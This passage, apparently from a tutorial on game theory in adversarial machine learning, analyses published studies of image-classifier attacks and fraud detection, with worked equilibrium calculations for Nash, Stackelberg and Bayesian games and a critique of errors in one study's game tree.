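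The order of play doesn't matter if the later player learns nothing about the earlier move. Niknami and colleagues make a broader claim, that order is unimportant and the game should count as simultaneous whenever players lack complete information about each other's actions. But with the 80% test, the bank does learn something, and it can do so only because the attack comes first. It has four plans again, one for each way of responding to the two results. To get its best guarantee, it follows the test two thirds of the time and runs B regardless of the result the rest of the time. It then catches 66% under either attack, between the 60% it can guarantee when the attack is hidden and the 70% it catches when it sees the attack.

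### The CAPTCHA study

Hossain, Tavakkoli and Sengupta (2022), in *A Game Theoretical vulnerability analysis of Adversarial Attack*, drew a game tree with payoffs from a real classifier. They generated 20,000 CAPTCHA images, each showing four characters that could be capital letters or digits. They trained a convolutional neural network, a standard type of image classifier, on 80% of the images and kept the other 4,000 for testing.

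They then attacked the test images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and the one-pixel attack. FGSM is the white-box attack that made a network misclassify a handwritten 2 as a 7 by changing every pixel slightly. The one-pixel attack changes the colour of a single pixel. It searches for the best position and colour with differential evolution, which repeatedly combines candidate changes into new ones. This search needs only the probabilities the network gives each label.

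In the study's tree, the attacker chooses one of these attacks, and the next branches depend on whether the classifier's accuracy is above or below 50%. The defender retrains the network on the original images together with the altered ones, and retrains it again if accuracy is still below 85%. The accuracies were:

| | After the attack | After one retraining | After two retrainings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
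| FGSM | 33% | 68.3% | 88.5% |
| One-pixel | 56% | 71% | 91.1% |

Hossain and colleagues turn these into payoffs on a scale from 0 to 10. The classifier's payoff is its accuracy divided by 10, and the attacker gets the rest. At 33% accuracy, for example, the classifier gets 3.3 and the attacker 6.7.

Backward induction starts from the final accuracies. If the attacker chose FGSM, the classifier ends with 8.85 and the attacker with 1.15. If he chose the one-pixel attack, they end with 9.11 and 0.89. The attacker compares 1.15 with 0.89 and chooses FGSM. Hossain and colleagues conclude that a defender can benefit from predicting this choice and preparing for it.

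### Which game did they draw?

Hossain and colleagues call their game both "simultaneous" and a Stackelberg game. It cannot be both, because a Stackelberg follower sees the leader's move. Their main equation, slightly simplified, is

$$\alpha^* = \arg\max_{\alpha}\; J_L\Big(\alpha,\; \arg\max_{w} J_F(\alpha, w)\Big)$$

where $\alpha$ is the attack, $w$ the classifier's settings, and $J_L$ and $J_F$ the payoffs of the leader and the follower. The inner part finds the best settings for a given attack, so the defender responds to an attack it has seen. It also needs the altered images before it can retrain on them. The game is therefore sequential, with the attacker first and observed.

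Either player can lead in a Stackelberg game. The defender led in Brückner and Scheffer's spam game, while the attacker leads here. *Game Theoretical Adversarial Deep Learning with Variational Adversaries*, by Chivukula, Yang and colleagues, also describes a sequential Stackelberg game, in which an adversary who alters images leads and a convolutional network follows.

Hossain and colleagues say their game opens with incomplete information because the classifier doesn't yet know which attack it faces. But their tree has no chance move that picks a type, and the attacker's payoffs are known, so a hidden choice between FGSM and the one-pixel attack would be imperfect information. They also call the first attack "black box", apparently because the defender doesn't know its type, although FGSM is a white-box attack.

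The defender makes hardly any decisions in this tree, because the branches at 50% and 85% are measured results and a fixed rule determines when to retrain. That rule is unclear: the study's procedure calls for the first retraining when accuracy is above 50%, yet the classifier was also retrained after FGSM had reduced its accuracy to 33%. In effect, only the attacker chooses, by picking the larger of two numbers.

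### Checking the payoffs

Hossain and colleagues also put the payoffs in a table, with the attacker's number first in each cell. For the one-pixel attack before retraining, they print 5.6 for the attacker and 4.4 for the classifier. These numbers are swapped, because a classifier with 56% accuracy should get 5.6. The error makes the attack look successful, although accuracy stayed above the study's 50% threshold. It doesn't change the attacker's choice, since FGSM gives him 6.7 at that stage, which is more than either number.

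A more serious problem is that the payoffs at the endings measure only the accuracy after the last retraining. Retraining doesn't undo what an attacker gained by getting through earlier. If the same number of images arrives at each of the three stages, the attacker's total is 6.7 + 3.17 + 1.15 = 11.02 with FGSM and 4.4 + 2.9 + 0.89 = 8.19 with the one-pixel attack. He still chooses FGSM, but its advantage grows from 0.26 to 2.83. The speed of retraining therefore matters a good deal to the defender, but the original payoffs don't reflect it.

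Both players also get a payoff of 0 if there is no attack. Taken literally, this means the classifier does better under an FGSM attack, where its payoff is 8.85, than under no attack. The mistake is harmless here only because the attacker never compares attacking with not attacking.

The final accuracies are probably also too high. Hossain and colleagues retrained on the same test images they used to measure accuracy, so some of the improvement may come from the network memorizing those images. The attacker also has no further move after the retraining, although he could run FGSM again on the new network. Goodfellow considers training on past attacks little more interesting than ordinary training with extra examples.

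It is also unclear why a defender would need this classifier. A website that generates a CAPTCHA already knows the answer, and a program that reads CAPTCHAs is normally a tool for getting past them. *A blessing in disguise* (2019) reverses the roles by having the website use adversarial examples, altering CAPTCHA images in ways that confuse programs but hardly bother people.

### When the attack type matters

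Suppose the defender in the CAPTCHA study could actually choose whether to retrain. It should retrain against both attacks, because retraining raises its final payoff from 3.3 to 8.85 against FGSM and from 5.6 to 9.11 against the one-pixel attack. Joining the two positions into an information set wouldn't change this, so not knowing the attack type doesn't lower the defender's payoff. The same is true of any tree where one response is best against every type, so checking for such a response is worthwhile before collecting evidence about the attacker.

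The study gets this result partly because it treats "retrain" as a single move. A defender who doesn't know the attack doesn't know which altered images to train on. The defender can make altered images in advance, but training on FGSM images may not help much against the one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

We can redraw the tree so that the uncertainty matters. The attacker chooses FGSM or the one-pixel attack. An information set joins the two resulting positions because the defender doesn't know which one the attacker chose. The defender then retrains on either FGSM images or one-pixel images, which gives four endings. Hossain and colleagues did not report how well training against one attack works against the other, so the 60 and 45 below are invented.

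| Classifier accuracy (%) | Attacker uses FGSM | Attacker uses one-pixel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained on FGSM images | 88.5 | 60 |
| Retrained on one-pixel images | 45 | 91.1 |

If the defender sees the attack first, it retrains on the matching images, the attacker chooses FGSM, and accuracy is 88.5%, as in the original study. If the attack is hidden, retraining only on FGSM images guarantees just 60%. The defender can raise the guarantee by choosing at random between FGSM and one-pixel images. If it retrains on FGSM images with probability $x$, accuracy is $45 + 43.5x$ under FGSM and $91.1 - 31.1x$ under the one-pixel attack. The two are equal, at about 72%, when $x$ is about 0.62.

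Hiding the attack therefore lowers the defender's accuracy by almost 17 percentage points. It also changes the attacker's best strategy from always using FGSM to using it about 42% of the time and the one-pixel attack otherwise, which limits accuracy to 72%.

The defender should try retraining on both kinds of image before accepting this loss. If the retrained classifier scored 86% under FGSM and 89% under the one-pixel attack, the defender could guarantee 86% and would lose only 2.5 points by not knowing which attack was used. Hossain and colleagues had the images to measure this, and the result would have been more useful to a defender than the attacker's choice between 1.15 and 0.89.

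In *Adversarial Example Detection Bayesian Game*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues give both players choices under this kind of uncertainty. An investigator trying to detect adversarial examples has a prior over the possible attack methods and decides how to divide the allowed false alarms between two tests. The attacker decides how strong to make the attack.

### Perfect recall and Kuhn's theorem

Information sets can also join positions that differ in what the player did earlier. Suppose the bank chooses a defence on Monday and again on Tuesday, the fraudster learns nothing in between, and changing defences is expensive. The bank wants to run defence A a third of the time without ever switching.

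The bank can randomize by drawing a plan for both days before Monday, running A on both days with probability 1/3 and B on both with probability 2/3. Game theorists call a random choice among complete plans a mixed strategy. The bank can instead use a behaviour strategy, which randomizes separately at each information set. It gets the same results if it chooses A with probability 1/3 on Monday and repeats Monday's choice on Tuesday.

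If a different employee chooses the defence each day and the bank keeps no record, one information set joins Tuesday's positions after A and after B, so Tuesday's employee can repeat Monday's choice only by luck. If both employees choose A with probability 1/3, the bank switches defences with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. They could still agree on a plan in advance, but no behaviour strategy would have the same effect.

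The bank in this example lacks perfect recall, which means that a player remembers what it knew at its earlier moves and what it chose. This is different from perfect information. A bank can remember all its own moves perfectly and never see any of the fraudster's. Sakos gives a simple test, which is that a player's own moves leading to any two positions in the same information set must be identical. On Tuesday, one position follows A and the other follows B, so the bank fails. (The test also covers what the player knew, because Sakos assumes that moves in different information sets have different names.)

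By Kuhn's theorem, every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has an equivalent behaviour strategy, one that reaches each ending with the same probability whatever the other players do. In Sakos's proof, the behaviour strategy's probability of a move at an information set is the probability that the random plan includes that move and all the player's earlier moves leading to the set, divided by the probability that the plan includes those earlier moves. For the bank with good records, the probability of choosing A on Tuesday after A on Monday is 1/3 divided by 1/3, or 1.

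Foo and Schipper (2025) report in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* that well-known textbooks and Kuhn's own later lecture notes prove only that, in a game with perfect recall, every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. Kuhn also proved the converse in 1953, that a game must have perfect recall if every mixed strategy has an equivalent behaviour strategy. A defender without perfect recall therefore has to decide whether it can coordinate its random choices in advance, because this can affect what it can achieve.

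Software that handles each input separately and keeps no log is like the bank with no records. In *Reflections and Fragments*, La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) state formally that defenders with restricted observations may lack perfect recall, so their mixed and behaviour strategies may not be equivalent.

Foo and Schipper extend the theorem to players who haven't thought of some of the possible moves. Being unaware of a move differs from being uncertain about it. A bank that is unsure whether it faces attack 1 or attack 2 has both positions in its information set and can give each a probability. If it has never imagined attack 3, its tree has no branch for that attack, and it gives the attack no probability. Foo and Schipper represent this with several trees, so a player at a position in the full tree may have an information set in a smaller one.

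They find that with perfect recall, each mixed strategy still has an equivalent behaviour strategy, provided that players don't invent false explanations for how they reached a position. But a behaviour strategy is no longer guaranteed an equivalent mixed strategy unless a player's awareness stays the same throughout any path of play. This is a strong condition, and it would rule out a bank that discovers attack 3 halfway through the game.

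### How quickly the tree grows

With two attacks and two responses, each round multiplies the number of endings by four, so a five-round tree has $4^5 = 1{,}024$ endings and a ten-round tree has more than a million. Chance moves multiply the number again. If the five-round tree began with a chance move that selected one of the 54 attacker types from the earlier example, it would have 55,296 endings.

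The number of plans grows much faster. If the defender sees each attack before responding and remembers everything, it has 2 information sets in the first round, 8 in the second, 32 in the third, and 682 over all five rounds. A complete plan specifies one of two responses at each information set, so there are $2^{682}$ plans, a number with 206 digits. Even if the defender leaves out instructions for positions that its own earlier choices rule out, $2^{62}$ plans remain, or more than four billion billion. Sakos warns that this exponential growth makes the strategic form impractical for large games.

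By Kuhn's theorem, a defender with perfect recall can use a behaviour strategy, which needs 682 probabilities, one for each information set, instead of one for every plan. Sakos notes that solving the game can be intractable without perfect recall.

Hiding the attacks joins positions into shared information sets, so the defender has fewer separate decisions to make, though the number of endings stays the same. If the defender learns nothing about the attacks during the five rounds, it can distinguish positions only by its own earlier responses, and the 682 information sets become 31.

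An analyst can also save work on the payoffs. If every round counts equally and the order doesn't matter, each payoff depends only on how often each of the four pairs of attack and response occurred, so the 1,024 endings have at most 56 different payoffs. However, a defender who keeps only these tallies, instead of a full record of play, forgets the order of its own responses and so no longer has perfect recall.

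## Choosing a solution concept

A game tree sets out the players' possible moves, but the analyst also needs a solution concept to work out which strategies they should choose. A solution concept is a rule that selects strategies meeting some condition, usually that no player would gain by changing only their own strategy. The choice of concept depends mainly on what the attacker sees before attacking and what the defender knows about the attacker.

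| Situation | Solution concept |
| --- | --- |
| Neither player sees the other's choice | Nash equilibrium |
| The players see earlier moves | Subgame-perfect equilibrium |
| The attacker sees the defender's strategy first | Stackelberg equilibrium |
| Neither sees the other's choice, and the attacker's type is unknown | Bayesian Nash equilibrium |
| The attacker sees the defender's strategy first, and his type is unknown | Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium |
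| The defender sees some evidence before acting | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium |
| The defender wants a guarantee whatever the attacker does | Minimax strategy |

### Nash equilibrium and minimax

In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. The concept assumes that both players know the payoffs. To check a candidate equilibrium, we hold the defender's strategy fixed and compute what each of the attacker's moves would earn against it. No move may earn more than the attacker's proposed strategy, so if that strategy mixes several moves, they must all earn the same. The defender's strategy must pass the same test against the attacker's. Testing single moves is enough because a mixture never earns more than the best move in it.

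In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measured payoffs that are useful for practising how to choose a solution concept. They studied transfer attacks, in which the attacker alters an image to fool his own surrogate model and then sends it to the real classifier, the target. The defender chooses between an ordinary target and a "defended" one, built to resist adversarial examples, and the attacker has the same choice for his surrogate.

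They collected 190 image classifiers and dropped nine that did not work with every attack. Of the remaining 181, 18 served as surrogates and 163 as targets. The targets came from two standard tasks, CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger images in 1,000 classes). The table gives the targets' average error rates over nine attacks, using the defended surrogate of middling robustness.

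| | Undefended target | Defended target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, no attack | 6.0% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-10, undefended surrogate | 77.4% | 14.8% |
| CIFAR-10, defended surrogate | 26.8% | 21.3% |
| ImageNet, no attack | 24.2% | 28.3% |
| ImageNet, undefended surrogate | 57.4% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet, defended surrogate | 32.4% | 32.6% |

On average, the attacker does better when his surrogate matches the target. Two of the weakest attacks were exceptions on ImageNet. The robustness of the defended surrogate made little difference.

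Fenaux and colleagues treat the contest as zero-sum, with the target's error rate as the attacker's payoff. One of the strongest attacks was VNI-FGSM, which is derived from the fast gradient sign method. On CIFAR-10, it caused an error rate of 29.47% when both the target and the attacker's surrogate were defended. If the attacker switched to an undefended surrogate, the error rate would fall to 15.68%. If the defender switched to an undefended target, it would rise to 29.82%. Neither gains by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. However, switching would raise the defender's error rate by only 0.35 percentage points, so a small measurement error could overturn this result.

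On ImageNet, the same attack gave these error rates:

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

Here the pair of defended models is not stable, because the defender could cut the error rate from 36.41% to 34.84% by switching. The attacker would then switch too and raise it to 58.16%, the defender would go back to a defended model, and the attacker would follow. Since no pair of fixed choices is stable, the players have to use mixed strategies.

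Let $q$ be the probability that the defender uses an undefended target. The error rates are then

$$\text{undefended surrogate: } 58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 30.01 + 28.15q$$

$$\text{defended surrogate: } 34.84q + 36.41(1-q) = 36.41 - 1.57q$$

The two surrogates give the same error rate, 36.07%, when $29.72q = 6.40$, so the defender uses an undefended target 21.53% of the time. The same calculation for the attacker gives $1.57/29.72$, so he uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time, and the error rate is again 36.07% against either target.

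This also shows that the defender's mixture is a minimax strategy. It keeps the error rate from going above 36.07%, and the attacker's mixture keeps it from going below that, so no other strategy could guarantee the defender a lower rate. One can check a minimax candidate by finding its worst result across all the listed attacks, then looking for an attacker's mixture that holds the defender to the same figure. The defender needs a complete list of attacks and its own payoffs, but it doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. In a zero-sum game, a player's Nash strategies are exactly its minimax strategies.

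The defender's best strategy depends a good deal on which attacks the game includes. A defender who prepared only for VNI-FGSM would use an undefended target 21.53% of the time. Another attack in the study, OPS with an undefended surrogate, caused error rates of 67.96% on undefended ImageNet targets and 32.01% on defended ones, so it would cause an error rate of 39.75% against this mixture. The defender would have done better to use a defended target every time, which keeps the error rate to at most 36.41% against either attack. When Fenaux and colleagues let the attacker choose among all nine attacks, the defender's share of undefended targets fell to 11.73%. The attacker used VNI-FGSM with a defended surrogate 95.82% of the time and OPS with an undefended one otherwise, for an error rate of about 36.23%.

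### What disclosure costs

Fenaux and colleagues examined how much a defender loses by disclosing whether its model is defended. An attacker who knows this can pick the matching surrogate. Against VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the error rate is then 58.16% if the target is undefended and 36.41% if it is defended. The defender therefore chooses the defended target, and its error rate is 0.34 percentage points higher than it would be without disclosure.

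They repeated the comparison for each of the nine attacks on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Disclosure raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose among the attacks, disclosure raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet and not at all on CIFAR-10. They conclude that transparency can conflict with security.

But a defender can disclose its policy without disclosing each choice. For example, it could announce that it uses an undefended model 21.53% of the time but keep secret which model handles a given image. The attacker would gain nothing from the announcement, since the error rate would still be 36.07% with either surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues did not allow this, because the defender in their disclosure game can commit only to one kind of model. The defender's loss of 0.34 points in that game therefore comes from revealing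 which kind of model is running, not from disclosing the policy.

If the defender kept the mixture but revealed every draw, the attacker would match his surrogate to each one, and the error rate would be 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09%. A defender who has to reveal its draws should instead always play the strategy with the 36.41% error rate.

Mixing helps on ImageNet largely because defended models make more mistakes even before an attack. With a defended surrogate, VNI-FGSM added 10.62 points to the error rate of undefended targets and only 8.07 to that of defended ones. The defended targets still ended up with more errors because they started at 28.34%, compared with 24.22% for the undefended ones. The payoffs also leave out unaltered images. Using the study's averages, if attackers alter fewer than about 13% of the images, undefended models make fewer errors overall whichever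 surrogate the attacker uses. The defender would then always run an undefended model instead of mixing.

The study's findings about testing are probably more useful to a defender. With undefended surrogates, the only kind used in earlier evaluations, the best attack added only 4.61 points to the error rate of defended CIFAR-10 models. With a defended surrogate, it added 17.19 points.

### Subgame-perfect and Stackelberg equilibrium

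When players see earlier moves, a Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose the bank from the earlier examples sees the attack before it responds, and threatens to stop accepting photographed cheques if it ever sees attack 2. The fraudster believes this and uses attack 1. The bank runs defence A, its best response, and never has to carry out the threat. Neither gains by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if the fraudster did use attack 2, closing the service would cost the bank far more than running defence B, so the fraudster has no reason to believe the threat.

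Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules this out by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, the part of the game tree that starts at a position where the player to move knows everything that has happened. Backward induction can be used to check a candidate equilibrium. The concept is much less useful when the defender can't see the attacker's type or method. The defender's information set then contains several positions, so no subgame starts there, and the extra requirement may not rule out any Nash equilibria.

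In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader commits to the strategy that does best once the follower has seen it and responded. Fenaux and colleagues treat white-box attackers and those who can query the target as followers, and treat attackers who have only a surrogate model as choosing at the same time as the defender.

Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, proved that a zero-sum game of this kind has an equilibrium when the leader must choose one neural network of a fixed size and structure. The leader's equilibrium choice is the network that adversarial training is meant to find. With a suitable loss function, it also has the highest accuracy under attack of any network with that structure. The proof doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find this network.

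Gao and colleagues also compared the orders of play. The classifier's loss is highest when it commits to a single network first, lower under simultaneous play with mixed strategies, and lowest when the attacker commits first, though these losses can be tied. The bank's earlier catch rates of 50%, 60% and 70% follow the same order.

If the follower has two equally good responses, the analyst has to specify which one he chooses. The choice doesn't affect the leader's payoff in a zero-sum game, but it makes a large difference in the earlier fraud example, where the fraudster finds attack 2 worth the extra work only if it gets 15 percentage points more of his cheques through. He is indifferent when the bank runs defence A with probability 7/12, or 58.3%. The bank then catches 67.5% of his cheques if he chooses attack 1 and 52.5% if he chooses attack 2.

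A "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium assumes that the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, and a "weak" one assumes the opposite. The bank can avoid depending on how the fraudster breaks ties by running A slightly less often. He then strictly prefers attack 1, and the bank still catches almost 67.5%.

One can check a Stackelberg candidate by working out how the follower would respond to the leader's other possible commitments, and whether any of them would leave the leader better off. With two attacks, it is enough to check the bank's pure strategies and the probabilities on either side of the point where the fraudster switches attacks.

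Commitment helps the bank here. If the bank and the fraudster choose at the same time, then in the only Nash equilibrium the bank still runs A with probability 7/12, but the fraudster uses each attack half the time and the bank catches only 60%. He can't settle on attack 1, because the bank would then want to run A all the time, and attack 2 would become worthwhile again. Once the bank has committed, it can't switch to running A all the time, so he can safely choose attack 1. The bank gains 7.5 points without changing its probabilities. However, the fraudster has to know and believe the bank's policy, usually because the bank has published it or he has watched long enough to estimate it.

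### When the attacker's type is unknown

In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type of attacker does as well as it can against the defender's strategy, and the defender does as well as it can on average over the types, weighted by its prior. The concept assumes that the players know what each type wants and how likely each type is.

In the earlier example with two kinds of fraudster, a novice can use only attack 1 and an expert can use either attack. Suppose 70% are novices. In one candidate solution, the bank always runs A and experts always use attack 2. An expert gets 60% of his cheques through with attack 2 and would get only 20% through with attack 1, so he has no reason to change. The bank catches 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 = 68% with A and would catch 56% with B, so it has no reason to change either.

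If only 30% of fraudsters are novices, always running A is no longer an equilibrium, because the bank would catch more with B. Experts now use attack 1 two sevenths of the time, which makes the two attacks equally common overall. The bank runs A a third of the time and catches 60% of attacks, the same share as if every fraudster were an expert. Knowing that some are novices helps the bank only if they make up more than half.

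A Bayesian Stackelberg equilibrium fits a defender who commits first and doesn't know which type will respond. The defender can check a candidate commitment by working out each type's response separately, averaging its own payoffs using the prior, and comparing the result with other commitments. Suppose the bank thinks there is a probability $r$ that attack 2 takes the fraudster extra work. If it uses A a third of the time, it catches 60% of the cheques from either type. If it uses A just under 58.3% of the time, it catches nearly 67.5% when attack 2 takes extra work and a little over 52.5% when it doesn't, for an average of about $52.5 + 15r$. The second commitment is better on average when $r$ is above 0.5, so the bank can use the prior to decide whether to take the earlier risk of being wrong about the extra work.

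### A defender who may use any classifier

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) lets the defender use any classifier, meaning any rule that sorts inputs into attacks and ordinary use. With 101 possible inputs, there are $2^{101}$ classifiers.

In this model, each input comes from an attacker with probability $p$ and from an ordinary user otherwise. An attacker who sends input $v$ earns a reward $R(v)$ and loses $c_d$ if the defender flags it. An ordinary user sends input $v$ with fixed probability $P_N(v)$, and the defender loses $c_{fa}$ by flagging an ordinary user's input. The attacker keeps the reward even when the input is flagged. This assumption fits a malicious app that makes money before the store removes it, but not spam that a filter blocks before anyone reads it.

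The defender's payoff, divided by $p$ for convenience, is

$$U^D = -U^A - F, \qquad F = \frac{1-p}{p}\,c_{fa} \times (\text{share of ordinary inputs flagged})$$

where $U^A$ is the attacker's payoff. As with the bank's false alarms earlier, the game isn't zero-sum, but $F$ depends only on the classifier and gives the attacker no reason to change his move. We can therefore add $F$ to his payoff, which becomes $U^A + F$, exactly the opposite of the defender's. The new game is zero-sum and has the same equilibria as the old one, so the defender's equilibrium strategy is minimax. Dritsoula and colleagues point out that it protects the defender even against an attacker who runs a badly tuned script.

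The argument fails when something that depends on the attacker's own move lowers the attacker's payoff but doesn't affect the defender's, like the fraudster's extra work on attack 2. The bank's equilibrium strategy against that fraudster therefore ran A 58.3% of the time, while its minimax strategy ran it a third of the time.

The form of the classifier follows from the attacker's indifference. If he sometimes sends $v_1$ and sometimes $v_2$, both must earn him the same. With $\pi(v)$ as the probability that the defender flags $v$,

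$$R(v_1) - c_d\,\pi(v_1) = R(v_2) - c_d\,\pi(v_2)$$

An input worth more to the attacker must therefore have a higher chance of being flagged. The defender can produce any such pattern of probabilities by drawing a threshold at random and flagging inputs whose reward reaches it. With 101 possible rewards, the defender needs at most 102 threshold classifiers, including one that flags nothing. The probability of drawing each threshold in the middle of the range is the difference between that reward and the next lower one, divided by $c_d$.

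The attacker, in turn, must leave the defender unsure whether to flag. For every input that the defender flags only some of the time, he sends it with probability

$$\alpha(v) = \frac{1-p}{p}\,\frac{c_{fa}}{c_d}\,P_N(v)$$

He copies the ordinary users, but only among the inputs that reward him most.

Dritsoula and colleagues give an example in which a user can access a server up to 100 times and an attacker earns 1 point per access. They set $p = 0.2$, $c_d = 120$ and $c_{fa} = 140$, and ordinary users access the server 20 times on average. According to the formulas, attackers then access it at least 23 times. The defender flags a user with $n$ accesses with probability $(n-23)/120$ if $n$ is above 23, and otherwise never flags the user. An attacker therefore earns 23 points on average for any number of accesses from 23 to 100.

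The defender flags only 64% of users with 100 accesses, which is strange because an ordinary user would practically never reach that number. In equilibrium, attackers almost never do either, so how the defender treats these users barely affects its payoff. In practice, it could flag all of them with almost no false alarms, and it would be better protected if an attacker made a mistake.

In another experiment, the defender had a second feature to look at. The defender's payoff rose while the attacker didn't know about this feature. Once both players knew that the classifier used both features, the defender was still better off than with one, but by much less.

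### Adding unknown objectives

The attacker's reward in that model is common knowledge. Dritsoula and colleagues warned that the game would be very different with two or more types of strategic attacker. Roussillon and Loiseau studied this case. An attacker of type $i$ gains $b_i(v)$ if input $v$ gets through and loses $d_i(v)$ if the defender detects it. His gains are the defender's losses, and vice versa. The defender has a prior $p_i$ over the types and incurs a false-alarm penalty $C_{fa}(v)$ that can differ between inputs. Unlike the earlier model, this one does not require that a detected attacker keep a reward, so it can also describe spam and card fraud.

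False alarms still depend only on the defender's strategy, so the argument about adding them to the attacker's payoff also applies here, and the defender's strategy in a Bayesian Nash equilibrium is again minimax. It covers the worst case only within each type, where the attacker does as much damage as it can, because the defender still averages over the types with its prior. If the prior is badly wrong, so is the guarantee. Roussillon and Loiseau note that the defender's strategy would also be minimax in a Stackelberg version, since committing to a minimax strategy neither helps nor hurts the defender.

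To find the classifier, suppose the defender decides to let type $i$ gain at most $G_i$ on average. It then has to flag every input $v$ often enough that

$$b_i(v) - \pi(v)\,\big(b_i(v)+d_i(v)\big) \le G_i$$

Rearranging gives a minimum flagging probability for each type. The defender uses the largest of these, because flagging any more would only add false alarms:

$$\pi_G(v) = \max\left\{0,\; \max_i \frac{b_i(v)-G_i}{b_i(v)+d_i(v)}\right\}$$

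For example, take a €100 payment and two types of fraudster. The first loses nothing if caught, and the defender wants to limit his expected gain to €70, so it must flag the payment with probability at least 30/100, or 30%. The second loses €50 if caught, and the defender wants to limit his expected gain to €40, which requires at least 60/150, or 40%. The defender flags the payment with the higher probability, 40%, which meets both limits. To apply the right probability to every payment, it draws one number uniformly between 0 and 1 and flags each payment whose $\pi_G$ is at least that number.

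Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate the model with 284,807 real card payments, replacing the 0.172% that were fraudulent with strategic attackers. A fraudster gains the amount $A$ of the payment if it goes through and loses nothing if it doesn't. Blocking an honest payment costs the bank a fraction $\ell$ of the amount. With one type, the formula reduces to $\pi_G = 1 - G/A$ for payments above $G$. The fraudster then expects to gain $A \times G/A = G$ from any such payment, so he gains nothing by trying a larger one.

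The bank still has to choose $G$. If it raises $G$ by €1, each fraudster gains €1 more, but the bank blocks honest payments above $G$ less often. It should stop when the two effects balance, which happens when

$$P(\text{honest payment} > G) = \frac{p_a}{(1-p_a)\,\ell}$$

where $p_a$ is the share of payments that are fraudulent. With $\ell = 0.006$, about 29% of honest payments should be above $G$, and with $\ell = 0.074$ only about 2.3%. In the first case, the bank flags a €700 payment about 90% of the time, which puts $G$ near €70. In the second, it flags the same payment about 10% of the time, and $G$ is near €630.

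The computation scales because the defender chooses one number per type of attacker, however many inputs there are. With $k$ yes-or-no features there are $2^k$ possible inputs, and a program that set a flagging probability for each would soon become too large. The loss from false alarms is an average over ordinary inputs, so the defender can estimate it from a labelled sample. The amount of computation then depends on the sample size. The chance of missing an exactly optimal strategy shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, although Roussillon and Loiseau can't give a general rate.

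The model's card example has 28 anonymized features, but the classifier uses only the amount, because nothing else affects the payoffs. This is reasonable if a fraudster can imitate an honest customer in every other respect. Otherwise, the classifier ignores useful evidence, unless the payoffs include the cost or difficulty of imitation. The model also fits spam and fraud better than altered photographs, because it assumes the attacker can choose any input, whereas someone altering a photograph starts from a particular image and can change it only slightly.

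### Beliefs after an alarm

The defender often sees some evidence before it acts. Suppose 20% of inputs are attacks, and a detector raises an alarm on 90% of attacks and 10% of ordinary inputs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm comes from an attack is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.18}{0.26} \approx 0.69$$

Without an alarm, the probability of an attack is 0.02/0.74, or about 3%. If blocking an ordinary input is as bad as letting an attack through, the defender should block whenever it believes the probability of an attack is above 50%, so it should block every input that sets off the alarm.

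This assumes that attackers don't adapt to the detector. Suppose each attacker can choose between a bold attack, which sets off the alarm 90% of the time, and a cautious one, which sets it off 10% of the time, as often as an ordinary input does. An attack that gets through is worth 7 points to the attacker if it is bold and 3 if it is cautious.

If every attacker is bold, the defender blocks the inputs that raise an alarm. A bold attack is then worth 0.7 on average and a cautious one 2.7, so attackers become cautious. If every attacker is cautious, an alarm carries no information and leaves the defender's belief at the prior of 20%. The defender therefore ignores alarms, and attackers become bold again.

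In equilibrium, 37.5% of attackers are bold. Of every 1,000 inputs, 200 are attacks, and these set off 80 alarms. The 800 ordinary inputs also set off 80, so an alarm means a 50% chance of an attack, and the defender is indifferent between blocking the input and letting it through. It blocks two thirds of the inputs that set off the alarm, which makes either attack worth 2.8 points. A defender who had measured the detector only on bold attacks would still think that an alarm meant a 69% chance of an attack. It would also underestimate the chance of an attack when there was no alarm, which is now 14%.

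The belief after an alarm also stops depending on the prior. If 30% of inputs are attacks, only a sixth of attackers are bold, and the belief is still 50%. This holds for any prior between 10% and 50%. The same is true in Dritsoula and colleagues' model. Their formula for the attacker's strategy implies that, for any input the defender flags only some of the time, the probability that it comes from an attacker is

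$$\frac{c_{fa}}{c_{fa}+c_d}$$

In the server example, this is 140/260, or about 54%, whatever share of users are attackers. When that share is larger, each attacker has to be more careful.

Strategies and beliefs form a perfect Bayesian equilibrium when every player's move is best given its beliefs at that point, and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever it applies. Checking a candidate involves calculating the defender's belief after each piece of evidence, confirming that the defender's response is best given that belief, and then confirming that no type of attacker would gain by behaving differently.

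Bayes' rule doesn't apply to evidence that has probability zero under the candidate strategies. Suppose there are two types of attacker, only bold attacks can set off the alarm, and both types attack cautiously under the candidate strategies. If an alarm goes off, the defender knows that the attack was bold, but Bayes' rule gives 0/0 for the probability of each type. The equilibrium definition lets the analyst choose the defender's belief about the type in this case. Some candidates are equilibria only if that belief is chosen to support them, so it is worth stating the belief and trying others.

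## Computing the classifier's strategy against several attack types

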